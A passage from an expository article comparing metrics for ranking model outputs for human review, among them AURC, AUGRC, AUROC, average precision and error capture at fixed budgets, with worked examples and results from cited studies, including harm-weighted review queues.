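| Third | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 75% | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The first ranking puts three of its four errors at the very bottom, where reviewers would find them at once, but the single error at the top accounts for 0.18 of its AURC of 0.195. (With three reviews, the first ranking catches three errors and the other two catch none.)

The second requirement assumes that AUROC defines ranking quality. AURC also improves whenever a wrong answer trades places with a correct answer just below it, but it gives more weight to swaps near the top of the list, while AUROC counts all such swaps equally. Whether this weighting is a defect depends on what the score is for.

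### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of released errors by the total number of outputs instead of the number released. They call the result the generalized risk. Its average over all coverages is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. For the five answers at the start of this section, the generalized risks are 0, 0, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and the AUGRC is 0.16.

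An error at position j now adds 1/n at every position from j onwards. Its total contribution is (n − j + 1)/n², which falls linearly from the most confident output to the least. An error on the most confident output counts twice as much as one in the middle of the list, compared with about eleven times as much under AURC when n is 1,000. Near the review boundary, the two metrics give errors almost the same weight.

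For errors that are simply right or wrong, AUGRC depends on only two numbers:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² / 2.

If you draw two outputs at random, AUGRC is the probability that the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. The formula's first term covers the case where the second output is correct. The second term covers the case where both are wrong and each is equally likely to rank higher. Traub and colleagues describe the probability without regard to which output comes first, but that probability is twice the AUGRC. With a perfect ranking, the first term is zero and only the second remains. AUGRC equals half the error rate when the ranking is random.

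Score A has an AUROC of 0.772, so its AUGRC is 0.228 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1²/2 = 0.0255. Score B has an AUROC of 0.842 and an AUGRC of 0.0193. B is therefore better than A on AUGRC, as it is on AURC.

The formula also shows that when two scores belong to the same model and the same answers, accuracy is equal, so AUGRC ranks them in the same order as AUROC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, makes this point and confirms the formula on its own data to within 0.00001. It therefore reports AUROC and results at a fixed operating point, and does not treat AUGRC as an independent check. The same applies to the manager in the example. AUGRC is useful for comparing different models, because it combines accuracy and ranking in one figure.

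### The 2024 benchmark

Traub and colleagues tested how much the choice of metric matters in practice. They ranked 13 confidence scores by AURC and by AUGRC on six image datasets, using 500 random resamplings of each test set. The three best scores changed with the metric on five of the six datasets.

On BREEDS, a dataset of everyday objects, one score rose from seventh by AURC to second by AUGRC, and another fell from fourth to ninth. Changes of rank on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, have little practical meaning because the eight best scores had AUGRCs between 0.00338 and 0.00344. In the paper's separate rankings on the original test sets, without resampling, the two metrics gave a different top three on only three of the datasets. The experiment shows that the metrics often disagree about which method is best, but it can't establish which metric is right because that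 depends on the five requirements.

Two methods tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, illustrate the disagreement. The first was a classifier trained to hold back a "reservation" when unsure. The second used MC dropout and measured how spread out the averaged prediction was. The first had better accuracy and AUROC, but the second had a better AURC.

The first method made 446 errors, and four of them caused the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. Traub and colleagues looked at the images behind both methods' most confident errors and found that they were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

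Wrong labels in the test set are a serious practical problem for AURC. A confident "error" may be a correct answer with a wrong label, and AURC gives it more weight than any genuine error ranked lower in confidence. In the running example, one additional error at the top of score B's list would raise its AURC from 0.027 to about 0.034, but its AUGRC only from 0.019 to 0.020. Anyone who compares methods by AURC should first recheck the labels of the few most confident errors, which takes minutes.

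### When confident errors deserve the weight

An organisation that releases only its most confident outputs has good reason to worry about errors among them. Suppose a hospital lets a system decide the 50 clearest cases out of 1,000 and has doctors read the rest. If the system gets one of the 50 wrong, selective risk is 2%, the error rate among unreviewed decisions. Generalized risk is 0.1%, because it divides the one error by all 1,000 cases, including the 950 that doctors read. Selective risk is the more relevant figure for a patient whose case no doctor read.

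Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for this purpose and object only to averaging it over all coverages. But Franc and colleagues showed that the average has a clear meaning too. The choice between the two areas depends on what the organisation wants to keep low. AURC averages the error rate among released outputs, which matters to the people who rely on them. AUGRC averages the number of released errors per output processed, which matters to an organisation that is harmed equally by each one. Averaged over all review budgets, the number of released errors per 1,000 answers is 25.5 with score A and 19.3 with score B.

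Both averages assume that every coverage is equally likely, which is true for few organisations. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for cases where some coverages are irrelevant. If the staff in the example will never check more than 10% of the answers, only coverages from 90% to 100% matter. The average generalized risk over that range is 0.068 for A and 0.081 for B, so A is better.

### Estimating the area from a sample

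A published AURC is an estimate. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual formula is biased in small samples, because an output's position in a sample only approximates its position among all possible outputs. The approximation is worst for the most confident outputs, which also have the largest weights. Zhou and colleagues examine two reasonable ways of estimating the weights. For the most confident of 1,000 outputs, one gives a weight of 7.5 and the other 6.9.

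Both estimators converge on the true value as the sample grows. The paper's proof bounds the error by a multiple of √(ln n / n). (The abstract prints √ln(n) / n, which would shrink much faster, but the conclusion agrees with the proof.) Under this bound, increasing the sample from 100 outputs to 10,000 cuts the error by a factor of about seven, compared with ten for an ordinary average. In experiments with image classifiers and Amazon reviews, Zhou and colleagues divided test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 items, and the estimates got steadily closer to the value for the whole set as the batches grew.

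Sampling noise can still be large at realistic sample sizes. If errors in the running example occur independently at the rates in the table of blocks, the AURC from a sample of 1,000 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.009 for score A and 0.005 for B, or about 19% of the area for each. AUGRC varies somewhat less, with a relative standard deviation of about 15% for A and 13% for B, because it depends less on a few confident errors.

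Zhou and colleagues also tested the SELE loss, a simpler quantity that Franc and colleagues had introduced to replace AURC in training. Franc and colleagues proved that AURC always lies between SELE and twice SELE. Zhou and colleagues concluded that SELE is a poor estimator of AURC, after finding that SELE usually underestimates it, that twice SELE usually overestimates it, and that larger samples do not reliably help.

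However, SELE and AUGRC have the same formula when no two outputs share a score. SELE gives confident errors less weight than AURC does, which makes it a poor estimate of AURC, but Traub and colleagues wanted that property in a metric. SELE also works well as a training target. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, training with SELE lowered AURC by 10% compared with standard training, as much as training with AURC did.

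### Ties and the end of the curve

Differences in software can matter as much as sampling noise. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found faults in two existing programs for computing AURC. One treated tied outputs as if they had a definite order, which added random noise. If many outputs share the highest score, the lowest coverage that a threshold can produce may be well above zero, and the other program let the risk drop to zero below that coverage. This made scores with many ties at the top look better than they were. The paper's version holds the risk constant from that lowest coverage down to zero coverage.

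Score C shows how large the effect can be. It gives every answer the same value, so its curve has a single point, at 100% coverage and 10% risk. Extending that risk back to zero coverage gives the correct area of 0.10. Drawing a straight line from that point to zero risk at zero coverage gives 0.05.

The same problem seems to affect recent work on language models. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), six models answered biomedical questions from the PubMedQA dataset. One control experiment switched off the step that checks the evidence, so the system fell back on a default answer with minimal confidence. That answer was wrong 82.5% of the time. Because the confidence score was constant, the AURC should be 0.825, and so should the risk at every coverage. The paper instead reports an AURC of 0.413 and a risk of 0.660 at 80% coverage, the values that a straight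 line from zero risk at zero coverage to 0.825 at full coverage would give.

This casts doubt on the main results as well. For all six models on PubMedQA, deferring a fifth of the questions (80% coverage) raised the error rate on the rest. Yet every model had an AURC well below its overall error rate, which would normally mean the confidence score was useful. Llama 3.3 70B had a lower AURC than DeepSeek's model, 0.429 against 0.444, despite making more errors at 80%, 90% and 100% coverage. The confidence scores may have worked well at low coverage, but an artificial drop to zero would produce the same pattern.

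Pooling data can also change the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides its images into five parts, tests a model on each part in turn and fits a separate temperature each time. Its AURC is the average over the five tests. The paper warns that a single curve for all the pooled predictions can have an appreciably different area, since the same confidence may mean different things under different temperatures. It also computes the area from a coverage of 1/n instead of zero and rescales it to match, so it compares only results it computed the same way.

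## Which metrics predict how many errors reviewers will catch

In the running example, score B is better by AURC, AUGRC and error-detection AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. But choosing score B would halve the number of errors caught in 50 reviews.

### AUROC as an average over every budget

AUROC makes no reference to a budget, but Gulati and Wunder prove that an exact formula links it to error capture:

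capture averaged over all budgets = prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUROC.

The average gives every budget from 0% to 100% the same weight. Stopping review at a randomly chosen output amounts to choosing a budget at random, because that output is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue. Average capture is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen error comes before that output. The output is itself an error with probability equal to the prevalence, and two random errors are equally likely to come in either order, which gives the formula's first term. Otherwise the output is correct, and the chance that the error comes before it is the AUROC.

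For score A, average capture is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.772 = 0.745, and for B it is 0.808. A random order gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking 0.95. With N outputs, the average over the budgets 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1 is higher by 1/(2N), which is 0.0005 for 1,000 outputs. Gulati and Wunder checked the formula on 12 sets of real scores, and it held to numerical precision.

An 80% budget therefore counts as much in the average as a 5% budget, although staff who can read 80% of the answers hardly need a ranking. In the example, about 97% of B's lead in average capture comes from budgets above 20%, and nearly half of it comes from budgets above 50%.

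Performance at small review budgets has little effect on AUROC. If 10% of items are errors, the difference between a perfect queue and a random one at budgets up to 5% accounts for only 0.0125 of the 0.5 AUROC gap between perfect and random ranking.

In principle, AUROC and the number of errors reviewers catch can disagree almost completely. If a score puts 50 of the 100 errors at the front of the queue and the other 50 at the very end, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, but 50 reviews catch 50 errors, the most possible. If another score puts 50 correct answers first and all 100 errors straight after them, its AUROC is 0.944, but 50 reviews catch no errors. Real scores rarely produce such extreme rankings, but the example shows that AUROC alone guarantees very little about how many errors a small review budget will catch.

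### When capture curves cross

The capture curve shows the share of errors caught at each budget b. For a large sample, both areas from the previous section are averages taken along this curve:

AUGRC = prevalence × average of (1 − capture)

AURC = prevalence × average of (1 − capture) / (1 − b).

The second formula follows from the identity for residual risk. Together with the AUROC formula, these formulas show that if two scores rank the same outputs, and one catches at least as many errors as the other at every budget and more at some, that score has the better AUROC, AUGRC and AURC. In that case, the manager can use any of the three to choose the better queue.

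If the curves cross, each score is better at some budgets, and which one ranks higher depends on how the metric weights the budgets. AUROC and AUGRC weight all budgets equally. AURC divides missed errors by 1 − b, so an error missed at an 80% budget counts 4.75 times as much as one missed at a 5% budget. AURC is therefore even less suited than AUROC to an organisation that can check only a few outputs.

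If AUROC favours one score and capture at 5% favours the other, their curves must cross. If two scores have equal AUROCs, their curves must either cross or be identical. But a change in which score has the higher AUROC doesn't show what happened at any particular budget. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) makes this point about populations whose mix of tasks changes. Its protocol compares scores at budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%, requires researchers to report both agreements and disagreements with AUROC, and forbids them to adjust the budget to make the two agree.

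### Six comparisons on mathematics problems

How often do real capture curves cross? Gulati and Wunder's comparison of probes with models' own judgement of their answers allows a direct check, because they report AUROC, average precision and capture for the same scores. (Average precision, explained below, gives more weight to errors near the front of the queue.)

The last two columns of the table give capture at a 5% budget as a share of its ceiling. All six prevalences are above 5%, so this ratio is also the share of reviews that found an error.

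| Model and problems | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-judgement | Average precision, probe | Average precision, self-judgement | Share of ceiling, probe | Share of ceiling, self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.848 | 0.498 | 0.295 | 59% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.538 | 0.419 | 65% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.697 | 0.584 | 0.350 | 82% | 43% |
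| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.914 | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.539 | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.888 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.690 | 92% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.865 | 0.696 | 0.867 | 0.673 | 100% | 79% |

AUROC and capture were both higher for the probe in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen on GSM8K, where AUROC was slightly higher for self-judgement, though the difference could not be distinguished from zero (95% interval −0.048 to +0.017). But at a 5% budget, the probe caught 43 of Qwen's 107 errors and self-judgement caught 33. A manager who looked only at AUROC would have seen no reason to train the probe, which requires thousands of checked answers. Average precision was higher for the probe in every case.

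The size of the AUROC gain poorly predicted the size of the gain in capture. Llama on MATH had the largest AUROC gain, 0.169, but capture rose by only 2.1 percentage points because the probe had reached the ceiling. For Gemma on GSM8K, AUROC rose by only 0.030, but capture rose by 22.5 points. As a share of the ceiling in each case, the capture gains were more similar, at 21% for Llama and 27% for Gemma.

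Across the six cases, the gain in share of ceiling has a rank correlation of 0.43 with the gain in AUROC and 0.66 with the gain in average precision. Six cases are too few to show that average precision is the better predictor.

### Forecasting capture from AUROC

A manager who knows only a score's AUROC and the prevalence can still estimate capture by assuming a shape for the scores. The simplest assumption is that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. AUROC then fixes how far apart the curves are, by a formula that Gulati and Wunder also use when selecting parts of the model for their probe:

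AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Together with the prevalence, this distance determines capture at any budget. Applied to the published AUROCs, the method gives these forecasts for a 5% budget:

| Model and problems | Probe, forecast | Probe, actual | Self-judgement, forecast | Self-judgement, actual |
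|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 40% | 49% | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 33% | 40% | 35% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 20% | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 25% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 17% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8% |

The forecasts for MATH are all accurate to within one percentage point, but those for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K are off by four to nine points. For both models, the probe did better than forecast and self-judgement did worse, so the method greatly underestimates the benefit of the probe for Gemma and picks the wrong score for Qwen.

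Sampling noise explains only some of this. Gemma made only 80 errors on GSM8K, so each of its capture figures has a standard error of about five points. But converting Gulati and Wunder's intervals to capture gives the probe an advantage of roughly 13 to 30 points for Gemma and 2 to 18 for Qwen. The forecast advantages, about 6 points for Gemma and −2 for Qwen, are below these ranges.

The method fails badly on the running example. It predicts that reviewers will catch 21 errors with score A and 29 with score B, but they actually catch 40 and 20. AUROC and prevalence can therefore predict the number of errors caught well when the scores have roughly the assumed shape, but you can't tell from either figure whether they do.

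Any forecast of how many errors reviewers will catch must account for the error rate. The probe's AUROC was almost the same for Gemma on GSM8K (0.879) as for Llama on MATH (0.865), but reviewing the 5% of answers it ranked most likely to be wrong caught 49% of Gemma's errors and 10% of Llama's, mainly because Llama made many more errors.

### Clear winners and close contests

When one score is much better than another, most metrics rank it higher. *B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) compares 14 ways of finding errors in stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports, opposes or takes no position on a subject. The comparison covers 12 combinations of four datasets and three language models. The paper's own score comes from a separate LLM that rates the evidence for each possible stance without seeing the first model's answer. This score had the highest average AUROC, 0.735,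 and would catch 41.1% of errors if reviewers checked 20% of cases.

The table shows the averages for four of the other scores. The first is based on the model's probability for its chosen label. The next two come from asking the model in two different ways whether its answer is correct. The fourth, label entropy, measures how much the model's answers vary when it labels the same text several times.

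| Score | AUROC | Average precision | Excess AURC (lower is better) | Capture at 10% | Capture at 20% | Capture at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.719 | 0.500 | 0.121 | 20.3% | 37.5% | 51.3% |
| Probability of "true" | 0.685 | 0.468 | 0.132 | 18.5% | 32.6% | 46.2% |
| Direct self-verification | 0.669 | 0.429 | 0.138 | 16.6% | 31.5% | 44.4% |
| Label entropy | 0.562 | 0.353 | 0.218 | 16.8% | 27.9% | 36.9% |

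At budgets of 20% and 30%, these scores rank in the same order by capture as by AUROC. At 10%, self-verification and label entropy have practically equal capture, even though self-verification is far ahead on AUROC, average precision and excess AURC. This is probably because the model usually gives a text the same label every time, which leaves a large group of texts tied on label entropy. The few texts whose labels vary contain many errors, so label entropy matches self-verification at the smallest budget but falls behind at larger ones. A team with a 10% budget would gain nothing on average by choosing self-verification over label entropy.

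*A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) tested how well AUROC predicts capture when the scores are closer, using nine combinations of dataset and model. The models marked blood vessels, skin lesions or polyps in medical images, and the study assumed reviewers would correct the 20% of pixels with the highest uncertainty.

Test-time augmentation, which measures how much predictions differ between transformed copies of an image, caught more errors than MC dropout in all nine combinations. It caught between 78% and 93% of errors, compared with between 58% and 81% for MC dropout. It also had the higher AUROC in all 24 comparisons of a separate series that gave both methods equal computing time.

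Test-time augmentation had a much smaller advantage over the plain baseline, which reviews the pixels whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In four of the nine combinations, the score with the higher AUROC had the lower capture. The rank correlation between the AUROC and capture margins was 0.70 (Spearman) or 0.50 (Kendall). If there were no ties, the Kendall figure means that in three out of four pairs of combinations, the one with the larger AUROC margin also had the larger capture margin.

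AUROC therefore seems to help predict how many errors reviewers will catch, but nine results are too few to show how well. A rough 95% interval for the Spearman correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.93, and the uncertainty is larger than that because several combinations use the same images. A 20% review budget is also large, so the results are weak evidence about teams that can check only 5%.

In the same experiments, Maganti and Gowda trained small models to predict errors from the uncertainty score and other features. These models improved capture at 20% in 16 of 18 tests, but the plain uncertainty score had the better AURC in three. So in at least one test, the trained model caught more errors but had the worse AURC.

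Calibration was a worse guide. Across the nine combinations, ECE was not positively correlated with AUROC. Maganti and Gowda do not report how ECE relates to capture, so this is only indirect evidence against using ECE.

In their results, capture also depends heavily on what a reviewer checks. For one polyp model with MC dropout, capture at a 20% budget was 46% when reviewers received fixed blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and 80% when they received the most uncertain patches. On one of the two retinal datasets, changing the unit of review changed which score was best in 63% of the settings tested. Pixel-level AUROC stays the same when the unit of review changes, so it can't predict the effect of that change.

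### A better classifier that finds fewer late flights

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gives an example with a very tight budget. They had AI coding agents repeatedly improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. They took two of the resulting classifiers, with AUROCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, and calculated how many positive cases each would find among a million cases a month if 1% were positive.

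| Cases reviewed each month | Found by the 0.7695 classifier | Found by the 0.7471 classifier | Found by random review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 562 | 603 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 1,351 | 1,287 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 3,714 | 3,462 | 1,000 |

The positives here are late flights rather than a model's errors, and AUROC measures how well a classifier separates late flights from punctual ones. The arithmetic is the same for a queue of model errors. The curves cross between budgets of 0.5% and 2%, and the classifier with the higher AUROC does worse at the tightest budget.

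The 0.022 gap in AUROC was about twice the typical variation between repeated runs of the same agent and model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka assumed that a missed case costs $100 and a false alarm $10. Under those assumptions, the classifier with the higher AUROC would cost about $4,500 more a month than the other with 5,000 reviews, but save about $27,700 with 100,000. They present the table as an illustration because they used the same flights to choose both classifiers and to score them.

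### Average precision

Average precision (AP) is a common alternative when the front of the queue matters most. At each error in the queue, precision is the fraction of items reviewed so far that are errors. AP is the average of these fractions over all the errors.

*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) gives a version for scores with ties:

AP = Σ_j (e_j / E) × (E_j / N_j).

Here e_j is the number of errors in the jth group of tied outputs, E_j and N_j are the numbers of errors and outputs through that group, and E is the total number of errors. In the running example, AP is 0.43 for score A, 0.31 for B and 0.10 for C. A score that is the same for every output has an AP equal to the prevalence.

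AP favours A because it gives small budgets more weight. For a large sample with ties broken at random, integration by parts gives

AP = (prevalence / 2) × (1 + average of (capture / b)²),

where the average is again over all budgets. The ratio of capture to budget is how many times more errors a queue catches than random review would. For score A, this ratio is 8 at a 5% budget and 1.15 at an 80% budget, and squaring makes the difference far larger. Budgets up to 5% supply 38% of the average for A, although they make up only a twentieth of the range. The formula also shows that AP obeys the same rule as the other metrics, and always favours a score whose capture curve is higher throughout.

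Some evidence suggests that this weighting helps. AP agreed with capture at 5% in all six of Gulati and Wunder's comparisons. Kivlichan and colleagues used essentially the same measure, calibration AUPRC, and it also agreed with review efficiency at small budgets. But AP is not tied to any particular budget, so it still ranks A above B when staff can check 200 answers, even though B catches more errors at that budget.

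AP is also hard to compare between datasets because it depends on prevalence. If an analyst removed 800 of the 900 correct answers at random, leaving a sample in which half the answers were wrong, score A's AP would rise from 0.43 to about 0.77, while its AUROC would stay the same. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn about this effect in their results, because half of the flights in their test set were late by design. In Gulati and Wunder's table, the probe's highest AP was 0.867, for Llama on MATH, where a constant score would get 0.494. For Gemma on GSM8K, the probe's AP was 0.498, while a constant score would get 0.061.

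AP can also depend on how the software handles tied scores. For score A, treating each tied group as a whole gives an AP of 0.43, while breaking ties at random gives about 0.48. APs are therefore comparable only if they come from the same outputs and the same program.

### Areas that stop near the budget

A more direct solution is to average only over the budgets that matter. The usual partial AUROC doesn't quite do this. *FairPOT* (2025), a paper on fairness in risk scores, describes the standard definition, which limits the area to low false-positive rates rather than small budgets. In a review queue, the false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that people check, so a 5% limit would allow 45 unnecessary reviews in the running example. Score A reaches this limit after about 90 reviews and B after about 73, so partial AUROC would average A over a wider range of budgets than B.

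*FairPOT* instead uses the highest-scoring fraction of cases, which it describes as easier to choose in practice. It measures how well a score separates positives from negatives among those cases. This is useful if reviewers might stop partway through the queue. If they read all of it, the number of errors in the queue matters and their order doesn't.

*Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) also sets its cutoffs by the fraction of an image marked as uncertain. This allows fair comparisons between methods whose uncertainty values are on different scales.

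The simplest partial area for an error queue is average capture up to the largest plausible budget. The partial AUGRC from the previous section is equivalent, since it equals the prevalence times one minus this average. The results for the running example are:

| Budgets averaged | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0% to 10% | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 0% to 20% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
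| 0% to 100% | 0.75 | 0.81 |

A partial area can still mislead if the range is too wide. The average up to 20% favours A, but a team that always checks 20% would catch more errors with B.

If the review budget varies, it makes sense to weight each budget by how often it occurs. Suppose staff can check 50 answers from some batches and 200 from others. Score A catches 40 errors with the smaller budget and 60 with the larger, while score B catches 20 and 70. If four batches in five get 50 reviews, the average number of errors caught per batch is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 with A and 30 with B. If only one batch in five gets 50 reviews, the averages are 56 and 60. A catches more errors on average if more than a third of the batches get the smaller budget. AUROC corresponds to the case where every budget is equally common.

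*Partial VOROS* (2025) applies a similar idea to costs. It considers only classifiers that stay within a maximum capacity and reach a minimum precision, then averages their performance over the costs that an organisation expects. The area within these limits can be very small even for the best classifier, so the paper divides it by the largest area the limits allow, for the same reason that capture is divided by its ceiling.

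These averages are mainly useful when the budget is uncertain. A manager who has a checked sample and knows that the staff can read 5% of the answers can measure capture at 5% directly, without averaging. A vendor that doesn't know its customers' budgets could publish the whole capture curve, or capture at several budgets such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

### The missing evidence on serious errors

None of these metrics can predict how many serious errors reviewers will catch without information about which errors are serious. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models when some mistakes are more serious than others, proves this for AURC. Two systems with right and wrong answers in the same order have the same AURC, even if one system's most serious errors are where nobody will review them. The proof covers every metric that depends only on this order. The paper also shows that one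 system can score better on AURC while the other scores better on a measure that accounts for how serious the errors are.

The standard metrics don't distinguish serious errors from other errors. Score B's queue contains 20 errors, including four of the ten serious ones. If those 20 had included all ten serious errors, or none, serious-error capture would have been 100% or 0%, but AUROC, AURC, average precision, ECE and ordinary capture would have been the same.

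In practice, serious errors might still tend to have low confidence, and a good AUROC would then be a useful sign. No published study appears to have tested this by checking, across many systems, whether ECE, AURC and AUROC correlate with the share of serious errors that reviewers catch. Maganti and Gowda come closest to this design, but neither they nor Sabbaghan and Caragea grade errors by severity. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* reports AUROC alongside the share of known major errors caught at review budgets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, but only for one translated corpus.

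A proper test would need many checked answers from each system. The running example has ten serious errors per 1,000 answers, so chance could easily explain why one queue catches four of them and another catches one.

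## Serious, confident and repairable errors

With 50 reviews, score A catches twice as many errors as score B but only one of the ten serious errors, while B catches four. Serious-error capture is therefore 10% for A and 40% for B. With 200 reviews, A catches two serious errors, as many as a random queue would catch on average, and B catches seven.

A manager who wants a single figure can weight each error by the harm it does, then measure the share of the total weight that belongs to errors reviewers catch. If a serious error counts as much as 20 ordinary ones, 10 serious errors and 90 ordinary ones have a total weight of 10 × 20 + 90 = 290.

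| Score, 50 reviews | Errors caught | Serious errors caught | Harm caught | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (expected) | 5 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 5% |
| A | 40 | 1 | 39 + 20 = 59 | 20% |
| B | 20 | 4 | 16 + 80 = 96 | 33% |
| Perfect ranking by harm | 50 | 10 | 40 + 200 = 240 | 83% |

Which score is better depends on how much weight a serious error gets. If one counts as w ordinary errors, A catches 39 + w units of harm and B catches 16 + 4w, so B is better when w is above about 7.7.

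Total capture can mislead in the same way with real scores. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* compared several ways of choosing which of 46,479 translations an expert should check. One score measured how rare and unformulaic the original passage was. Another added how much the translation differed from two other models' translations.

| Score, 20% budget | All errors caught | Minor errors caught | Major errors caught |
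|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the passage | 39.0% | 35.9% | 48.7% |
| Rarity plus disagreement | 38.4% | 31.3% | 60.6% |

The two scores catch practically the same number of errors in total. But the study's estimates imply that the combined score catches about 160 more major errors and 200 fewer minor ones, so it is better if a major error matters at least 1.2 times as much as a minor one. Its real advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the researcher chose the mix of its two components to catch major errors. Mixes chosen the same way caught an average of 54.9% of major errors on held-out passages, with substantial variation.

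### Ranking by expected harm

Suppose that harms add up, that every review takes the same effort, and that reviewers correct every error they see. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong and h the harm it would do if it were wrong and released without review. Releasing the output without review does p × h harm on average, and reviewing it prevents that harm. With M reviews, reviewers prevent the most harm on average by checking the M outputs with the largest p × h. Any other selection includes an output with a smaller product than one it leaves out, so swapping the two would prevent more harm on average.

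An output can often be wrong in several ways, some worse than others. Then p × h becomes a sum over the kinds of error, with each kind's probability multiplied by its harm. If only serious errors matter, the rule reduces to ranking outputs by the probability of a serious error.

The rule still holds when nobody knows how many outputs staff will have time to review. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) prove this in *A new perspective on classification* for tasks with uncertain payoffs, such as investigating suspicious card transactions for a bank. Staff are never more likely to reach a later task in the queue than an earlier one, so the most valuable tasks should go first.

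In tests on 14 datasets about fraud, credit, marketing and customer cancellations, models trained to rank had an average expected profit of 0.36 when they learned from payoffs and 0.25 when they learned only from yes-or-no outcomes. The payoff models were slightly less likely to pick successful tasks, with an expected precision of 0.61 against 0.66. Results varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations of about 0.17 for profit and 0.25 for precision.

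Harm is unusually easy to estimate in fraud detection, because the harm from a missed fraud is roughly the transaction amount, which the bank knows before anyone investigates. With an LLM's answers, somebody usually has to estimate the harm, but even a rough estimate can help. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers in the running example concern high-stakes questions, and these contain all ten serious errors and no others. Staff who ignored confidence and read 50 of those 100 at random would catch five errors on average, no more than with score C. Those five errors would account for 100 units of harm, or 34% of the total, slightly more than staff would catch using B's queue.

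### Why the probabilities need to be accurate

A queue ordered by confidence alone needs no calibration, but a queue ordered by p × h does. Take two answers and time for one review:

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | 1 | 20 |
| True chance of error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| True expected harm | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Expected harm using stated confidence | 0.30 | 0.20 |

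A reviewer given accurate probabilities reads Y, which leaves 0.40 units of expected harm. Given the stated confidences, the reviewer reads X instead and leaves 1.00 units, even though those confidences correctly rank the two answers by how likely each is to be wrong.

The stated confidence understates X's chance of error by a quarter and Y's by four-fifths. Understating both by the same factor would do no harm, because the products would keep their order. ECE is a poor warning of unequal understatement because it measures the difference between confidence and accuracy rather than a ratio. That difference is only 0.04 for Y, compared with 0.10 for X.

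The probabilities also have to be accurate for high-harm outputs. A score can be well calibrated overall but overconfident on those outputs, and the medical triage results in the first section suggest that this happens with many models.

### When some reviews take longer

A one-line answer may take a minute to check, and a long report an hour. If output i takes t_i minutes and the staff have T minutes in total, the manager faces a 0–1 knapsack problem, which is to choose the set of outputs with the largest total p × h whose review times add up to no more than T.

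The usual shortcut is to rank outputs by expected harm per minute of review, p × h / t. Park and colleagues point out that this is an approximation, because staff cannot usefully review half an output. Suppose staff have 60 minutes to review two outputs. A report takes all 60 minutes and carries 10 units of expected harm, while a short answer takes 10 minutes and carries 2. The short answer ranks first because it carries 0.20 units per minute, compared with 0.17 for the report. Reviewing it leaves only 50 minutes, which is too little for the report, so staff prevent 2 units of harm instead of the 10 they could have prevented by reviewing the report.

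The shortcut works well when there are many short reviews. If staff follow the list until an output no longer fits, they fall short of the best possible result by at most the expected harm of that output. When there are only a handful of long reports, a computer can easily find the exact solution. Vanderschueren and colleagues leave tasks of unequal size for future work, giving large loans as an example of cases that need more resources.

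The assumption that harms add up can be less realistic than the assumption of equal cost. If the same wrong figure appears in five answers to one customer, correcting the first may make the other four obvious. Correcting only one of two dangerous errors in a treatment plan may leave the patient no safer. In such cases, the value of a review depends on what else is in the queue, so no fixed ranking of single outputs is guaranteed to be best.

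### Errors that reviewers can repair

So far, we have assumed that reviewers fully correct every error they see. If a review removes only a fraction f of an error's harm, the review is worth p × h × f. Park and colleagues use this idea to rank answers. They multiply the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily the error can be repaired and how much harm it would do, then divide by the cost of review, which they set to 1 for every answer.

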